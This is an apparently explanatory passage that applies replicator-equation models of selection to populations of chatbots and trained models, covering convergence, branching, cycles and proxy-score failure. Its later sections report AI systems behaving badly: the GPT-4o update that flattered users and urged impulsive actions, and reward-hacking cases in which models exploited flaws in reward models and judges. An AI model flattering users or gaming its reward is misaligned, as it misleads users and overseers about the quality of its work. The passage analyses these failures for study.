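With the values from the fixed-score example (a = −1, V₀ = 1, m₀ = 2 and x* = 0), the population narrows exactly as before for any b, but the mean depends strongly on b.

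| b | 2a + b | Mean at t = 10 | Mean at t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 0.021 | 0.00002 |
| 0 | −2 | 0.095 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.44 | 0.045 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 9.2 | 89 |

With b = 3, the fitness peak is always at 1.5 times the current mean. The population moves outward toward it and narrows as it does. In the chatbot example, where x is formality, each increase in the average makes an even more formal style the best. The chatbots also become more alike, as they would if they were converging on a fixed optimum.

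The row for b = 1 is at the boundary of the NIS condition, because a + b = 0. The mean's distance from x* and the standard deviation both shrink as 1/√t, so the mean stays exactly two standard deviations from the optimum. With b = 1.5, the mean is 4.3 standard deviations away at t = 10 and 13.4 at t = 1,000. The population still converges to x*, but it draws on variants further and further out in its tail. A population of 32 would soon run out of such variants, though an infinite population never does.

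If 2a + b = 0 and d is not zero, there is no singular point and the mean drifts forever, though slowly. With a = −1, b = 2, d = 1 and V₀ = 1, the mean moves 1.5 units by t = 10 and only 3.8 by t = 1,000.

*An effective replicator equation for games with a continuous strategy set* (Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok, 2013) adds mutation to the same game, with a = −1. Mutation stops the variance from falling to zero, so the mean approaches x* exponentially when b < 2 and moves away from it exponentially when b > 2. The threshold is the same as without mutation. The paper's simulations, on the range [−20, 20], start with two equal clusters at −7.9 and 8.0. With b = 1.8, the cluster that started at 8.0 collapsed by about t = 0.05, and the other moved toward x* = 0 and had almost settled there by t = 15. With b = 2.2, the cluster that started at −7.9 collapsed and the other moved outward.

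The fitness formula explains which cluster survived. The mean started at 0.05, so the right-hand cluster's initial fitness advantage was 15.9 × (0.05b − 0.1), which changes sign at b = 2. The two clusters were so nearly balanced that a small change in b reversed the result.

On a bounded range, the runaway has to stop at one end. Cressman and Hofbauer prove that both ends are then stable, and a tight cluster goes to the end on its own side of x*. Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok expect the same with mutation, except that the population forms a narrow cloud at the end instead of a single point. Their simulations support this, but their exact solution covers only the unbounded line.

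### How one cluster becomes two

When a is positive and 2a + b is negative, a tight cluster first moves toward x* and then spreads out. For a normal population with a = 1 and b = −10, the mean's distance from x* is proportional to 1/V⁴, where V is the variance, so the mean has covered 94% of the way to x* by the time the variance has doubled. Once the mean is at x*, fitness is a(x − x*)² plus a constant, so variants on both sides score higher than those in the middle.

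Biologists call this *evolutionary branching*, and some use it to model how one species can become two without geographical separation. They usually study it with adaptive dynamics, a method that follows a single-type population as rare mutants arrive and replace it. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) describes how the second type arises in such a model. As the resident trait nears x*, its rate of change approaches zero. If the growth rate of a rare mutant curves upward at x*, a mutant can appear on the other side of x* and coexist with the resident. If the growth rate has a maximum at x*, every mutant dies out.

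The coefficients a and b have separate effects on the split. Consider two types at equal distances on either side of x*. If b is negative, the rarer type has the advantage, so the two can coexist whatever the sign of a. But if a is negative, a variant at x* outscores both and replaces them. If a is positive, the variant at x* loses and variants further out outscore the pair, so the pair moves apart until it reaches the ends of the range. Crowding, in which similar variants take users or reward from one another, can make b negative and a positive at the same time.

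When the population is split between the two ends, the shares depend on the point where the two types score equally, and the mean need not equal x*. In the opening example, x* is 0.125, but the mean settles at −d/b = 0.1. Cressman and Hofbauer prove that a population whose support contains both ends reaches this state from any starting shares. Their proof again uses relative entropy, because the final mixture scores higher in any other population than that population's average.

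A population can also keep two types when 2a + b is positive, as long as b is negative. A tight cluster would move away from x*, but a population that already includes both ends can still settle into a mixture. The weaker type survives only if negative frequency dependence can offset the constant advantage that d gives the other type. With a = 1, b = −0.5 and d = 0.2 on [−1, 1], the shares settle at 70% on the right end and 30% on the left. If d is 1 instead, the right end has higher fitness by at least 1 whatever the mean, so the left-hand type disappears.

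When a and b are both positive, each end's advantage over the other grows with its share of the population. With a = 1, b = 1 and d = 0.2, and the middle of the range already empty, the right end wins if it starts with more than 40% of the population. On [−1, 1], both ends can win only if b is larger than |d|, because otherwise the right end's lead over the left, 2(bm + d), never changes sign. Cressman and Hofbauer omit this condition and describe both ends as possible winners whenever b is positive. With b = 0.1 and d = 0.5, the right end leads by at least 0.8 at every possible mean and wins from any start that includes it, even though x* is inside the range, at −0.24.

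Zero-sum contests cannot produce either effect in this model. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) applies the continuous replicator equation to such contests, in which swapping the two players reverses the sign of the payoff. The term bxy stays the same when x and y are swapped, so b must be zero. With one trait and a quadratic payoff, scoring models by wins and losses against one another therefore acts like a fixed score. With more traits, the payoff can contain terms that do reverse sign, such as x₁y₂ − x₂y₁, where the subscripts number each player's traits.

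### When the population stays spread out

None of the seven cases leaves a population spread over a range of traits. Such a spread requires a = 0, which Cressman and Hofbauer set aside as degenerate. Fitness is then (bm + d)x plus a constant, a straight line whose slope depends on the mean m. If b is negative, the slope reaches zero when the mean reaches −d/b, and selection stops with many types still present.

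Karev gives an example on the range [0, 1] with b = −2 and d = 1. The starting density falls exponentially, and selection flattens it into a uniform distribution with mean 0.5. A normally distributed population on the whole real line keeps its original variance forever while its mean moves to −d/b.

But nothing restores the spread if a disturbance changes it. In the [0, 1] example, every distribution with mean 0.5 is a resting state, including one with half the population at each end and one with every member at 0.5. Hingu and colleagues cite a general theorem by Matthijs van Veelen and Peter Spreij that a population state can recover from every small disturbance under the replicator equation only if it consists of finitely many types. Even a slight curvature is enough to end the spread. With a = −0.001, a normal population with variance 1 loses half its variance in 500 units of time.

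### Edges, the infinite line and other payoffs

The quadratic is an approximation around x*, but the model puts the two types as far from x* as the range allows, where the approximation is least reliable. If a developer limits a setting to values between −1 and 1, the model predicts types at −1 and 1. Widening the limits to −2 and 2 moves the predicted types to −2 and 2, although the score has not changed.

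Without the limits, the variance V of a normal population becomes infinite in finite time when a is positive. Negative frequency dependence cannot prevent this, however strong it is, because b does not appear in the equation for V. For the payoff x², Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok found that the variance becomes infinite from every starting value even with mutation.

A payoff that stops rising with distance fixes both problems. Cressman and Hofbauer replace the quadratic term with 2x² − x⁴ and keep a negative b, on the whole real line. Near zero, this is close to a quadratic with a = 2, so variants on both sides outscore those in the middle. Further out, the fourth-power term cancels more of the quadratic. The full expression reaches its maximum of 1 at x = 1, where the quadratic alone would give 2, and falls to about 0 at x = 1.41, where the quadratic would give about 4.

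If the initial support contains both −1 and 1, the population converges to an even split between them. The payoff determines these two values, which lie in the interior of the trait space. The split is stable because an excess at 1 raises the mean, and with b negative, a higher mean favours −1.

Other payoffs can create risks that a quadratic payoff rules out. Under a quadratic payoff, the rest of the population affects a variant's relative fitness only through the mean trait. Cressman discusses an example by Oechssler and Riedel, −x² + x²y², in which the average squared trait matters instead. Against variants between −1 and 1, the trait 0 always wins. But in a population that contains only 0 and 10, the type at 10 takes over once its share exceeds 1%. Expanding this payoff to second order around zero leaves only −x², under which 0 would win from any share.

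## Many traits at once: what selection narrows and what it leaves alone

A chatbot has many traits besides formality, such as the length of its answers and how often it refuses requests, and a test may score only a few of them. With n traits, x becomes a list of n numbers, and so does the population mean m. The quadratic fitness function keeps its form:

f(x) = xᵀAx + xᵀBm + dᵀx + constant.

A and B are now n × n matrices, and d is a list of n numbers. For two traits, xᵀAx is A₁₁x₁² + 2A₁₂x₁x₂ + A₂₂x₂². The diagonal entries of A are the curvatures for each trait alone. The off-diagonal entries describe how traits interact, for example if a test penalises long answers less when the style is formal. B describes how the population's mean in each trait changes the value of every trait.

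### The covariance equation

The covariance matrix Σ describes the spread of a normal population. Its diagonal holds the variance of each trait, and its other entries show how strongly the traits vary together. The logarithm of a normal density is −½(x − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m) plus a constant, so its quadratic part is −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x. Under the replicator equation, the log density changes at the rate f(x) − f̄, whose quadratic part is xᵀAx. Matching the two gives

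Σ(t)⁻¹ = Σ(0)⁻¹ − 2At, or equivalently dΣ/dt = 2ΣAΣ.

Matching the linear parts gives the equation for the mean:

dm/dt = Σ[(2A + B)m + d].

Cressman and colleagues derived the same equations by another route. As with one trait, B does not appear in the equation for the spread.

The diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹ for a trait is the reciprocal of that trait's variance among members that are alike in every other trait. With negative curvature, this entry grows at a constant rate of twice the curvature's magnitude. Each direction therefore narrows at a rate set by its own curvature, whether it is a single trait or a fixed combination such as "longer and more formal". If two uncorrelated traits start with variance 1 and have curvatures of −1 and −0.01, their standard deviations at t = 1,000 are 0.022 and 0.22.

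Selection does not directly narrow the population in a direction where the score is flat. The formula for Σ(t) above shows that the covariance shrinks to zero only if the curvature is negative in every direction. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) gives the same formula but states that it is enough for no direction to have positive curvature.

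More traits also make a monoculture by trait harder to reach. If 95% of a population is within the tolerance on each of ten independent traits, only about 60% is within the tolerance on all ten.

### An unscored trait that moves anyway

Suppose a test scores formality, with the optimal level at 0, and ignores answer length. Then A has −1 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and B and d are zero. Both traits start with variance 1. Their initial correlation is 0.9, because formal chatbots tend to write longer answers. Mean formality starts at 2 and mean length at 0, in standard units.

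| Time | Mean formality | Variance of formality | Mean length | Variance of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | −1.20 | 0.460 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.048 | −1.71 | 0.229 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0050 | −1.79 | 0.194 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | 0.190 |

Selection on formality shifts the mean length by 1.8 and removes 81% of the variance in length, although the test never measures length. Formality changes exactly as it would if it were the only trait.

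At the start, a chatbot's length equals 0.9 × (formality − 2) plus an independent remainder with variance 0.19. Chatbots with the same formality get the same score, so selection multiplies their shares by the same factor and never changes how lengths vary among them. Once every chatbot has a formality of 0, the average length is 0.9 × (0 − 2) = −1.8, and only the remainder still varies. The same reasoning applies to any score that doesn't depend on length, quadratic or not. In a population of 32, chance would eventually remove the remaining variance too.

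Chatbots that are equally formal but give answers of different lengths score the same on the test. A developer who looked only at the outcome might wrongly conclude that the test rewards short answers, but could discover the mistake by comparing such chatbots.

*Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games* (Jaćimović, 2022) offers another way to understand the sideways movement. For a fixed score, a normal population under the replicator equation follows the natural gradient of mean fitness. This means it makes the change that raises mean fitness the most among all changes to the distribution that are equally large in relative entropy. In the example, lowering mean formality by 1 and mean length by 0.9 raises the score as much as lowering formality alone by 1. But changing formality alone is initially 5.3 times as large a change in relative entropy, because few of the chatbots are both casual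 and long-winded.

### When the population returns to x*

With one trait, a population without gaps in its support converges to the singular point x* if a and 2a + b are both negative. With several traits, testing each one separately can give the wrong answer. Suppose both traits have curvature −1 with no interaction in A, and B has zeros on its diagonal and 3 in its other two entries. If only one trait varies, its b is zero, so it returns to its optimum at 0. When both vary, each trait's peak depends on the mean of the other. If the mean is at (1, 1), the fitness peak is at (1.5, 1.5), and the population keeps moving outward along the diagonal.

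One remedy is to apply the one-trait test to every combination of traits. Cressman and Hofbauer's condition then requires xᵀ(2A + B)x to be negative for every nonzero x. Cressman and colleagues define a CSS for several traits this way, but the condition is stricter than necessary for normal populations. In one of their examples, each trait again has curvature −1, but the entries of B are unequal. The peak for formality is at 0.125 times the mean length, and the peak for length is at twice the mean formality.

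If both traits always have equal values, the population keeps moving away from zero. But a normally distributed population with independent traits eventually moves back toward zero. When both means and both variances start at 1, mean length rises to 1.24 and then falls to 0.53 by t = 10. It falls because mean formality drops from the start, which removes the pressure toward longer answers. This cannot happen when the traits are always equal, because formality cannot drop unless length drops too.

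If we rescale the traits so that every direction has curvature −1, a normal population converges to x* from any starting mean exactly when every eigenvalue of B has a real part below 2. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction it does not turn; complex eigenvalues involve rotation.) The eigenvalues are 1 and −1 in the example with unequal entries, and 3 and −3 in the runaway example. The initial correlation does not matter unless it is perfect, because in these units selection gradually makes the spread equal in all directions.

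For other starting distributions near x*, Cressman and colleagues prove less. If the support may have gaps, x* must meet the NIS condition in every direction. This condition is also sufficient if the payoff is symmetric, or if some share of the population has exactly the trait values x*. If the support contains the straight line from x* to each of its points, the CSS condition is necessary, and the stronger condition that B never stretches a vector to twice its length or more, in the rescaled units, is sufficient. Under the stronger condition, the fitness peak is always closer to x* than the population mean is, and selection can eliminate the outer traits in rounds, as it does with one trait. Cressman and colleagues leave open whether the CSS condition alone is sufficient.

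### How combined traits can split a population

A population can spread out if the score has positive curvature in just one direction, even if it narrows in every other direction. That direction can be a combination of traits. Suppose formality and length each have curvature −1, but A₁₂ = 1.5. Changing either trait alone lowers the score. Raising or lowering both equally gives a curvature of −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so a long formal style and a short casual style can both score higher than the middle.

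Under a fixed score, one of these styles would eventually take over unless their scores were exactly equal. If crowding makes b less than −1 along the diagonal, the population instead moves toward x* and then splits into two types that differ in both traits.

*Complexity and Diversity* (Doebeli and Ispolatov, 2010) studies this effect in a model of ecological competition. Similar individuals compete most strongly, which favours rare types, while the environment supports the largest population at one central combination of traits. Let the matrix C describe how quickly competition weakens as the difference between two individuals grows, and let the matrix K describe how quickly the environment becomes less favourable away from the centre. Expanding the model around the centre gives the curvature matrix A = C − K.

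If the traits do not interact, diversity persists only if at least one trait has positive curvature by itself. Adding traits with negative curvature does not change this. If every trait is exactly on the boundary, with zero curvature, the diagonal of A is all zeros. The eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, so here they sum to zero. Any nonzero interaction, positive or negative, therefore gives A at least one positive eigenvalue, and the population diversifies along the corresponding eigenvector.

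Interactions can have the same effect even if every trait has negative curvature. For two traits with curvature −ε, and interactions in C and K drawn uniformly between −δ and δ, Doebeli and Ispolatov calculate that the probability of diversification is (1 − ε/2δ)². With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, this is 56%. In simulations with more traits, they set the diagonal of C to 0.2 and of K to 1, so each trait alone was far from diversifying. The probability still approached one as the number of traits grew.

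That result depends on keeping the typical size of each interaction fixed as traits are added. The number of pairwise interactions rises from one with two traits to 105 with fifteen, so the total amount of interaction grows too. The largest eigenvalue of a random symmetric matrix grows roughly with the square root of the number of traits. If individual interactions weakened at the same rate, adding traits would not have this effect.

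A population in this model can also be diverse without splitting into separate types. With the bell-shaped functions used for these calculations, the population settles into one broad hump. Doebeli and Ispolatov get separate clusters when they use functions with flatter tops.

Débarre, Nuismer and Doebeli (2014), in *Multidimensional (co)evolutionary stability*, distinguish three effects of having more traits. The first is that more traits give more chances for one to be unstable, even without interactions. For example, if each of 20 independent traits has a 5% chance of positive curvature, the chance that at least one has it is 64%. Doebeli and Ispolatov found no such effect because they fixed every trait's curvature in advance. The second effect comes from interactions and grows with the number of traits. The third comes from correlations within the population, which can change whether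 the mean reaches x* but not whether other variants can invade once the population is there. Likewise, in the equations above, Σ multiplies the movement of the mean, but the curvature A does not depend on Σ.

When more than one direction has positive curvature, the starting spread helps determine where the population splits. In *On the importance of evolving phenotype distributions on evolutionary diversification*, Henriques, Ito and colleagues (2021) show that the shape of the trait distribution influences how a population that performs two tasks splits. It can split into a division of labour, or into one strain that does both tasks and another that does neither. In a simple case of the covariance equation, every direction has curvature 1, and two traits start with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The variance along the population's long axis becomes infinite at t = 0.26, while the variance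 along its short axis would take until t = 5.

A population with many traits may also never reach the point where it could split. *Individual-Based models for adaptive diversification in high-dimensional phenotype spaces* (2015) cites evidence that this splitting, called branching, becomes more likely with more traits if the population first reaches an equilibrium. But in a general class of competition models, the probability that the traits instead change chaotically approaches one as the number of traits grows.

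### Random curvature and trained networks

An argument from random matrices seems to make monoculture almost impossible when there are many traits. If a symmetric matrix contains normally distributed random numbers with mean zero, and half as much variance off the diagonal as on it, the chance that every direction has negative curvature is 50% for one trait, 15% for two and 2.5% for three. The chance falls faster than exponentially as traits are added. If A were such a matrix, almost every population with many traits could spread in some direction.

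This argument is weak for a fixed score because it relies on the curvature at a typical point. Selection moves the population uphill, and at a smooth interior peak no direction can have positive curvature. The argument is stronger when variants affect one another's fitness, because the mean can then settle at a singular point that is not a fitness peak, as it does before evolutionary branching.

The curvature matrices of trained neural networks also look quite different from such random matrices. In 2016, Levent Sagun, Léon Bottou and Yann LeCun measured the curvature of the training loss with respect to the weights of small networks. After training, most eigenvalues were close to zero, and a few were much larger. If the score is minus the loss, selection would quickly reduce variation in the few steep directions and barely affect it in the many flat ones. Variety would then last mainly because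 differences in the flat directions are nearly neutral, with no advantage for diverse types.

This evidence covers only weights, while selection in PBT also acts on hyperparameters, whose curvature may be different. It also comes from a fixed loss, so it does not show what happens when models compete for users. Finally, a flat direction in the weights does not always preserve variety in behaviour. In some networks, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged, so models that differ only along that direction would behave identically.

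### Payoffs that make a population circle

With more than one trait, B can be nonzero in a zero-sum contest, but it must be antisymmetric, meaning that Bᵢⱼ = −Bⱼᵢ. Such a B can produce cycles. The simplest case is the disc game, in which a player at x earns x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ against an opponent at y. If rock is at (1, 0), and scissors and paper are one third and two thirds of the way counterclockwise around the unit circle, then rock earns 0.87 against scissors, scissors earns the same against paper, and paper earns the same against rock. A player at the centre ties with everyone.

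Here A is zero, so a normal population keeps its original spread forever. If both variances are 1 and the traits are uncorrelated, the mean circles the centre at a constant distance, completing a turn every 6.3 units of time. A population near rock favours paper, a population near paper favours scissors, and so on. Selection continues throughout but produces no lasting improvement.

*Disc Game Dynamics* extends this analysis to nearly all symmetric two-player zero-sum games. A suitable change of coordinates turns such a game into a sum of disc games, exactly or to any desired accuracy. The replicator equation then describes a set of linked oscillators, and the population keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting state. The population can circle endlessly only if the centre lies among the available players. If all the players lie to one side of the centre, they can be ranked without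 cycles.

Copying in separate rounds makes the circles grow. If each round multiplies shares by exp(0.1·f(x)) and then rescales them, the mean moves in short straight steps, each taking it slightly farther from the centre. After 200 rounds, it is 2.7 times as far from the centre as it was at the start.

Negative curvature turns the circles into an inward spiral. With curvature −1 in each trait, the disc-game payoff multiplied by 10, and starting variances of 1, the mean makes about six turns by t = 1,000. Over that time, its distance from the centre and the variances all fall by a factor of 2,001. Cycling payoffs alone therefore do not protect a population from becoming a monoculture by trait.

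### Why similar competitors form a ranking

As a population narrows, it can also lose the cycles among its members. Cebra and Strang show that a smooth payoff is nearly linear over a small enough region. If the slope there is not zero, the result of a contest is close to the difference between the two competitors' ratings, as in the Elo system for chess. As such a population concentrates, the probability that its results contain no cycles approaches one.

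The slope is typically nonzero when selection pushes a population against the edge of the trait range. The slope is zero at an interior singular point, and cycles can survive there however narrow the population becomes. For two traits with curvature −1 and a disc-game payoff multiplied by β, the formula in Cebra and Strang gives a ratio of cyclic to ranked variation of β²/4. With β = 2, cycles account for half of the variation in results even in the limit.

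Cebra and Strang also simulated finite populations with four traits and randomly generated payoffs. In one setting, contest results in the starting population were entirely cyclic, with no overall ranking. By the end of selection, the cyclic share had fallen to 6%. A ranking formed fastest when only the top 10% could reproduce, because this narrowed the population fastest. Of the changes they tried, only large mutations prevented a ranking from forming.

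A consistent ranking among similar models may therefore break down when a different kind of opponent enters. Cebra and Strang give an example from the board game Go, where players appear to have a clear ranking by skill. Researchers trained programs that beat superhuman Go systems but lose to amateur human players.

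## When the score is only a proxy for what is wanted

Selection acts on the score, so a population narrows or splits in the same way whether or not the score measures anything useful. The effect on *true value*, which is what the developer or user wants, depends on how the score differs from it.

Some differences between the score and what is wanted, such as a constant error, do not affect the shares. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the same example for picking the best of several outputs, where a constant error does not change the ranking.

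Three kinds of difference matter more. The proxy can peak at the wrong trait value, it can be accurate on the data behind it and wrong elsewhere, or it can contain random error. For a fixed proxy f(x) and true value g(x), multiplying the replicator equation by g(x) and integrating over x gives

d(average of g)/dt = covariance of f and g across the population.

Average true value rises while variants with higher scores also tend to be better, and falls once they tend to be worse.

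### A displaced optimum

Let the score be −x² and true value −(x − 1)², so the score peaks at 0 and true value at 1. The population starts as a bell curve with mean 3 and variance 1. The exact solution for a fixed score gives a mean of m = 3/(1 + 2t) and a variance of V = 1/(1 + 2t) at time t. Average true value is then −[(m − 1)² + V].

| Time | Mean trait | Average score | Average true value | Correlation of score and true value |
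|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −10 | −5 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | −1.33 | −0.33 | 0.38 |
| 1.3 | 0.83 | −0.97 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.14 | −0.07 | −0.78 | −0.54 |
| 100 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.98 | −0.24 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | −1 | – |

At first, the average score and the average true value both rise, because moving from 3 toward 0 also means moving toward 1. The population mean passes 1 at t = 1, but the average true value keeps rising until t = 1.3 because the variance is still shrinking. The average true value then falls to −1 as the population settles at 0, while the average score continues to rise.

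A developer who validated this proxy on the starting population would find a 0.99 correlation with true value. By t = 10, the correlation is negative among the variants that selection has left.

The way the population converges does not show whether it is heading to the right point. Repeated runs from different starting points would all end at 0, so their agreement would show only that they shared a proxy. True value can also rise steadily while the population converges to the wrong point. From a starting mean of −3, average true value rises from −17 to −1 without ever falling, even though the population ends at 0.

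Stopping at t = 1.3 would avoid most of the loss, but the developer can find that moment only by measuring true value. If the developer switches to the right score later, the population will adapt slowly because it has already lost most of the variance it needs.

Displacement can arise, for example, when a network's current score stands in for its performance at the end of training, as in PBT. Selection on a proxy can also shift traits that the proxy doesn't measure, if they are correlated with ones that it does.

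### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case that resembles a displaced optimum. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

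OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new version generally looked good, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test with a small share of users. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the deployment evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users and launched the update. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began reverting the update three days later.

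If users' immediate approval peaks at a more agreeable style than is good for them, selecting on approval will improve a curt model but make a balanced one worse. A larger A/B test would have measured approval more precisely without correcting this mismatch. This reading is plausible but not proven, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own.

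ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so one mistaken choice between two variants could reach many people. OpenAI could reverse it quickly because it still had the earlier version. If a population has fully converged on the wrong variant, copying alone cannot restore the variants it lost.

### Where a quadratic fits and where it misleads

A quadratic closely approximates any smooth score near an interior peak with nonzero curvature, but a close fit near the peak does not determine where the population ends up.

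Suppose the true value is −x² and the proxy is −x² + 0.2x³, with traits ranging from −6 to 6. At x = 0.5, the cubic term is a tenth the size of the quadratic term. At x = 5 the two cancel, and at x = 6 the proxy score is 7.2, compared with 0 at the true optimum, x = 0.

If the population starts as a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, it seems at first to settle at 0. Average true value improves from −1 to about −0.3 by t = 2, when only 0.2% of the population is near 6. By t = 4, more than 99.9% is near 6, and average true value is close to −36. With 32 variants, probably none would start near 6, so this failure would occur only if mutation produced one there.

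Other shapes mislead in different ways:

- **Plateaus.** Suppose every variant between −1 and 1 gets full marks, and the score falls as the square of the distance beyond that range. From a uniform start on [−2, 2], the population ends up spread evenly over the plateau. A quadratic fitted to the whole range has a curvature of about −0.21 and wrongly predicts a collapse to 0.
- **Several peaks.** A quadratic fitted at one peak contains no information about the others. If one variant in a million sits on a peak 0.5 higher, its type takes about 28 units of time to reach half the population. Until then, the quadratic describes the population well.
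- **Thresholds.** If longer answers score higher up to a limit and zero beyond it, the population concentrates just below the limit. The best trait value is then right next to a very bad one, so even a small displacement is costly.

A proxy can miss a cliff like this even with unlimited data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with a trait x that ranges from 0 to 1. True value rises in a straight line to its peak, then drops steeply to zero at x = 1. The proxy is a straight line through the origin, fitted to exact data spread evenly over the range. If the peak is at x = 0.99 with height 1, the proxy's mean squared error is only 0.003. Yet the proxy is highest at x = 1, where it predicts 0.995 and the true value is zero. Fitting separate proxies to two halves of the data does not expose the error, because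 both fits give the same line.

If selection acts on this proxy from a uniform start, average true value rises from 0.5 to 0.87 at t = 15. It then falls to 0.63 at t = 100 and 0.10 at t = 1,000. The proxy is wrong over 1% of the range, but selection moves the whole population into that part.

### Overoptimisation of reward models

The best evidence on this kind of failure comes from reward models, which are networks that developers train on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. Developers then train a chatbot to score well on the reward model, often with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. Under this penalty, the best chatbot's probability for each answer is the original probability multiplied by exp(β × reward), rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. This is the replicator solution for a fixed score, with answers as the types, the original chatbot as the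 starting population and β as time. A monoculture here would be one chatbot giving nearly the same answer every time.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far optimising a proxy score helps. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model labelled the comparisons used to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then optimised against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

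In both cases, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the gain in gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the relative entropy between the optimised and original chatbots, and α and β are fitted constants. (This β is unrelated to the one above.) The formula is quadratic in the amount of optimisation, not in a trait. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies reached higher gold scores before declining.

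Independent, normally distributed noise added to the gold score cannot explain the fall, because a higher proxy score would still mean a higher gold score on average, though by less than the proxy suggests. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy may favour length beyond the point where it helps. But a displaced optimum also produces a rise and a fall, so the shape of the curve alone does not identify the cause.

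*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes an exploitable error in a reward model, which had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

More preference data delays the problem, but with sharply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a term that increases by only 40% over that 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, growth with the logarithm itself fits about as well, so the exact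 formula is less certain than the fact that growth is slow.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied a different proxy, in which the training reward was an inexpensive AI judge's score of a model's answers against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one graded the model on a separate benchmark. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak. The stronger judge is also a proxy, though a better one, but a constant bias in either judge could not make their scores move in opposite directions.

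The model's answers also lost variety and came to resemble templates. Yang and colleagues reduced both effects by ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each step. Ignoring about half of them reduced the drop on science questions to 16.4 points. The replicator equation does not explain this benefit, because in an infinite population random omissions would average out over time and leave nearly the same end state. Yang and colleagues suggest that the omissions add noise to updates that depend on a single criterion, which makes shortcuts harder to learn, but they present this only as an intuition.

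Training on a proxy sometimes worsens the wanted result without improving it first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) compares a legal-reasoning model before and after training on a proxy reward. On 320 held-out questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, while answers became longer and used more legal language. In other cases, an average hides the damage, as in the robot training described in *CriticHack* (2026), where the success rate rises while one type of failure becomes more common.

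### Noise that averages out and noise that stays

If every evaluation uses new test questions, a variant that is lucky in one round is no more likely to be lucky in the next. In an infinite population, good and bad luck cancel among the many variants with the same trait value, so the trait distribution changes as it would without noise. In a population of 32, luck affects each round's selection, but the errors average out over time. A variant's mean score over 200 independent rounds has about one fourteenth the error of a single score.

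If the questions stay the same, each variant keeps the same error, which acts like an extra trait that always raises the score. Suppose the errors are initially normally distributed with variance s² and independent of x. In an infinite population, the average error after time t is s²t, so the reported score rises steadily above the true value, while x evolves as it would without noise.

In a finite population the errors are limited in size, but they still affect which variant wins. With a score of −x² and errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, a variant 0.3 away from the optimum loses only 0.09, so it can easily outscore a variant at the optimum that has a less favorable error. Copying still reduces the population to the variant with the highest total of −x² and error, so a monoculture can form around a lucky variant as readily as around a good one.

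The *winner's curse* is the tendency of the highest measured score to overstate the winner's true value. It occurs even if each score is correct on average, because choosing the highest favours positive errors. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for normally distributed scores. The winner's expected true lead over the average candidate is its measured lead multiplied by the share of score variance that comes from true differences. Suppose 16 candidates have true values with a standard deviation of 1 point and independent errors with a standard deviation of 3. True differences then account for a tenth of the variance. On average, the winner's measured lead is 5.6 points, of which only about 0.56 is real.

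Retesting the winner on fresh questions removes the lucky error from its score, but not a bias in the test itself. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) makes the related point that when options carry different fixed biases, choosing the highest score also selects for bias.

Noise can even lower true value when most mutations are harmful. Suppose each proposed change makes a program 3 points worse, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points. A rule that keeps any change with a positive measured gain accepts about 16% of them. The accepted changes have an average measured gain of 1.6 points, although each makes the program 3 points worse. Gao and colleagues' argument about independent noise applies to selection among existing answers, so it does not cover a stream of new changes that are mostly harmful.

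### Luck in self-improvement loops

Hu and Tang tested these effects in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each generation, a model proposed four rewrites, scored them on a fixed set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang estimated true accuracy on 600 other questions. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were improvements, depending on the setting.

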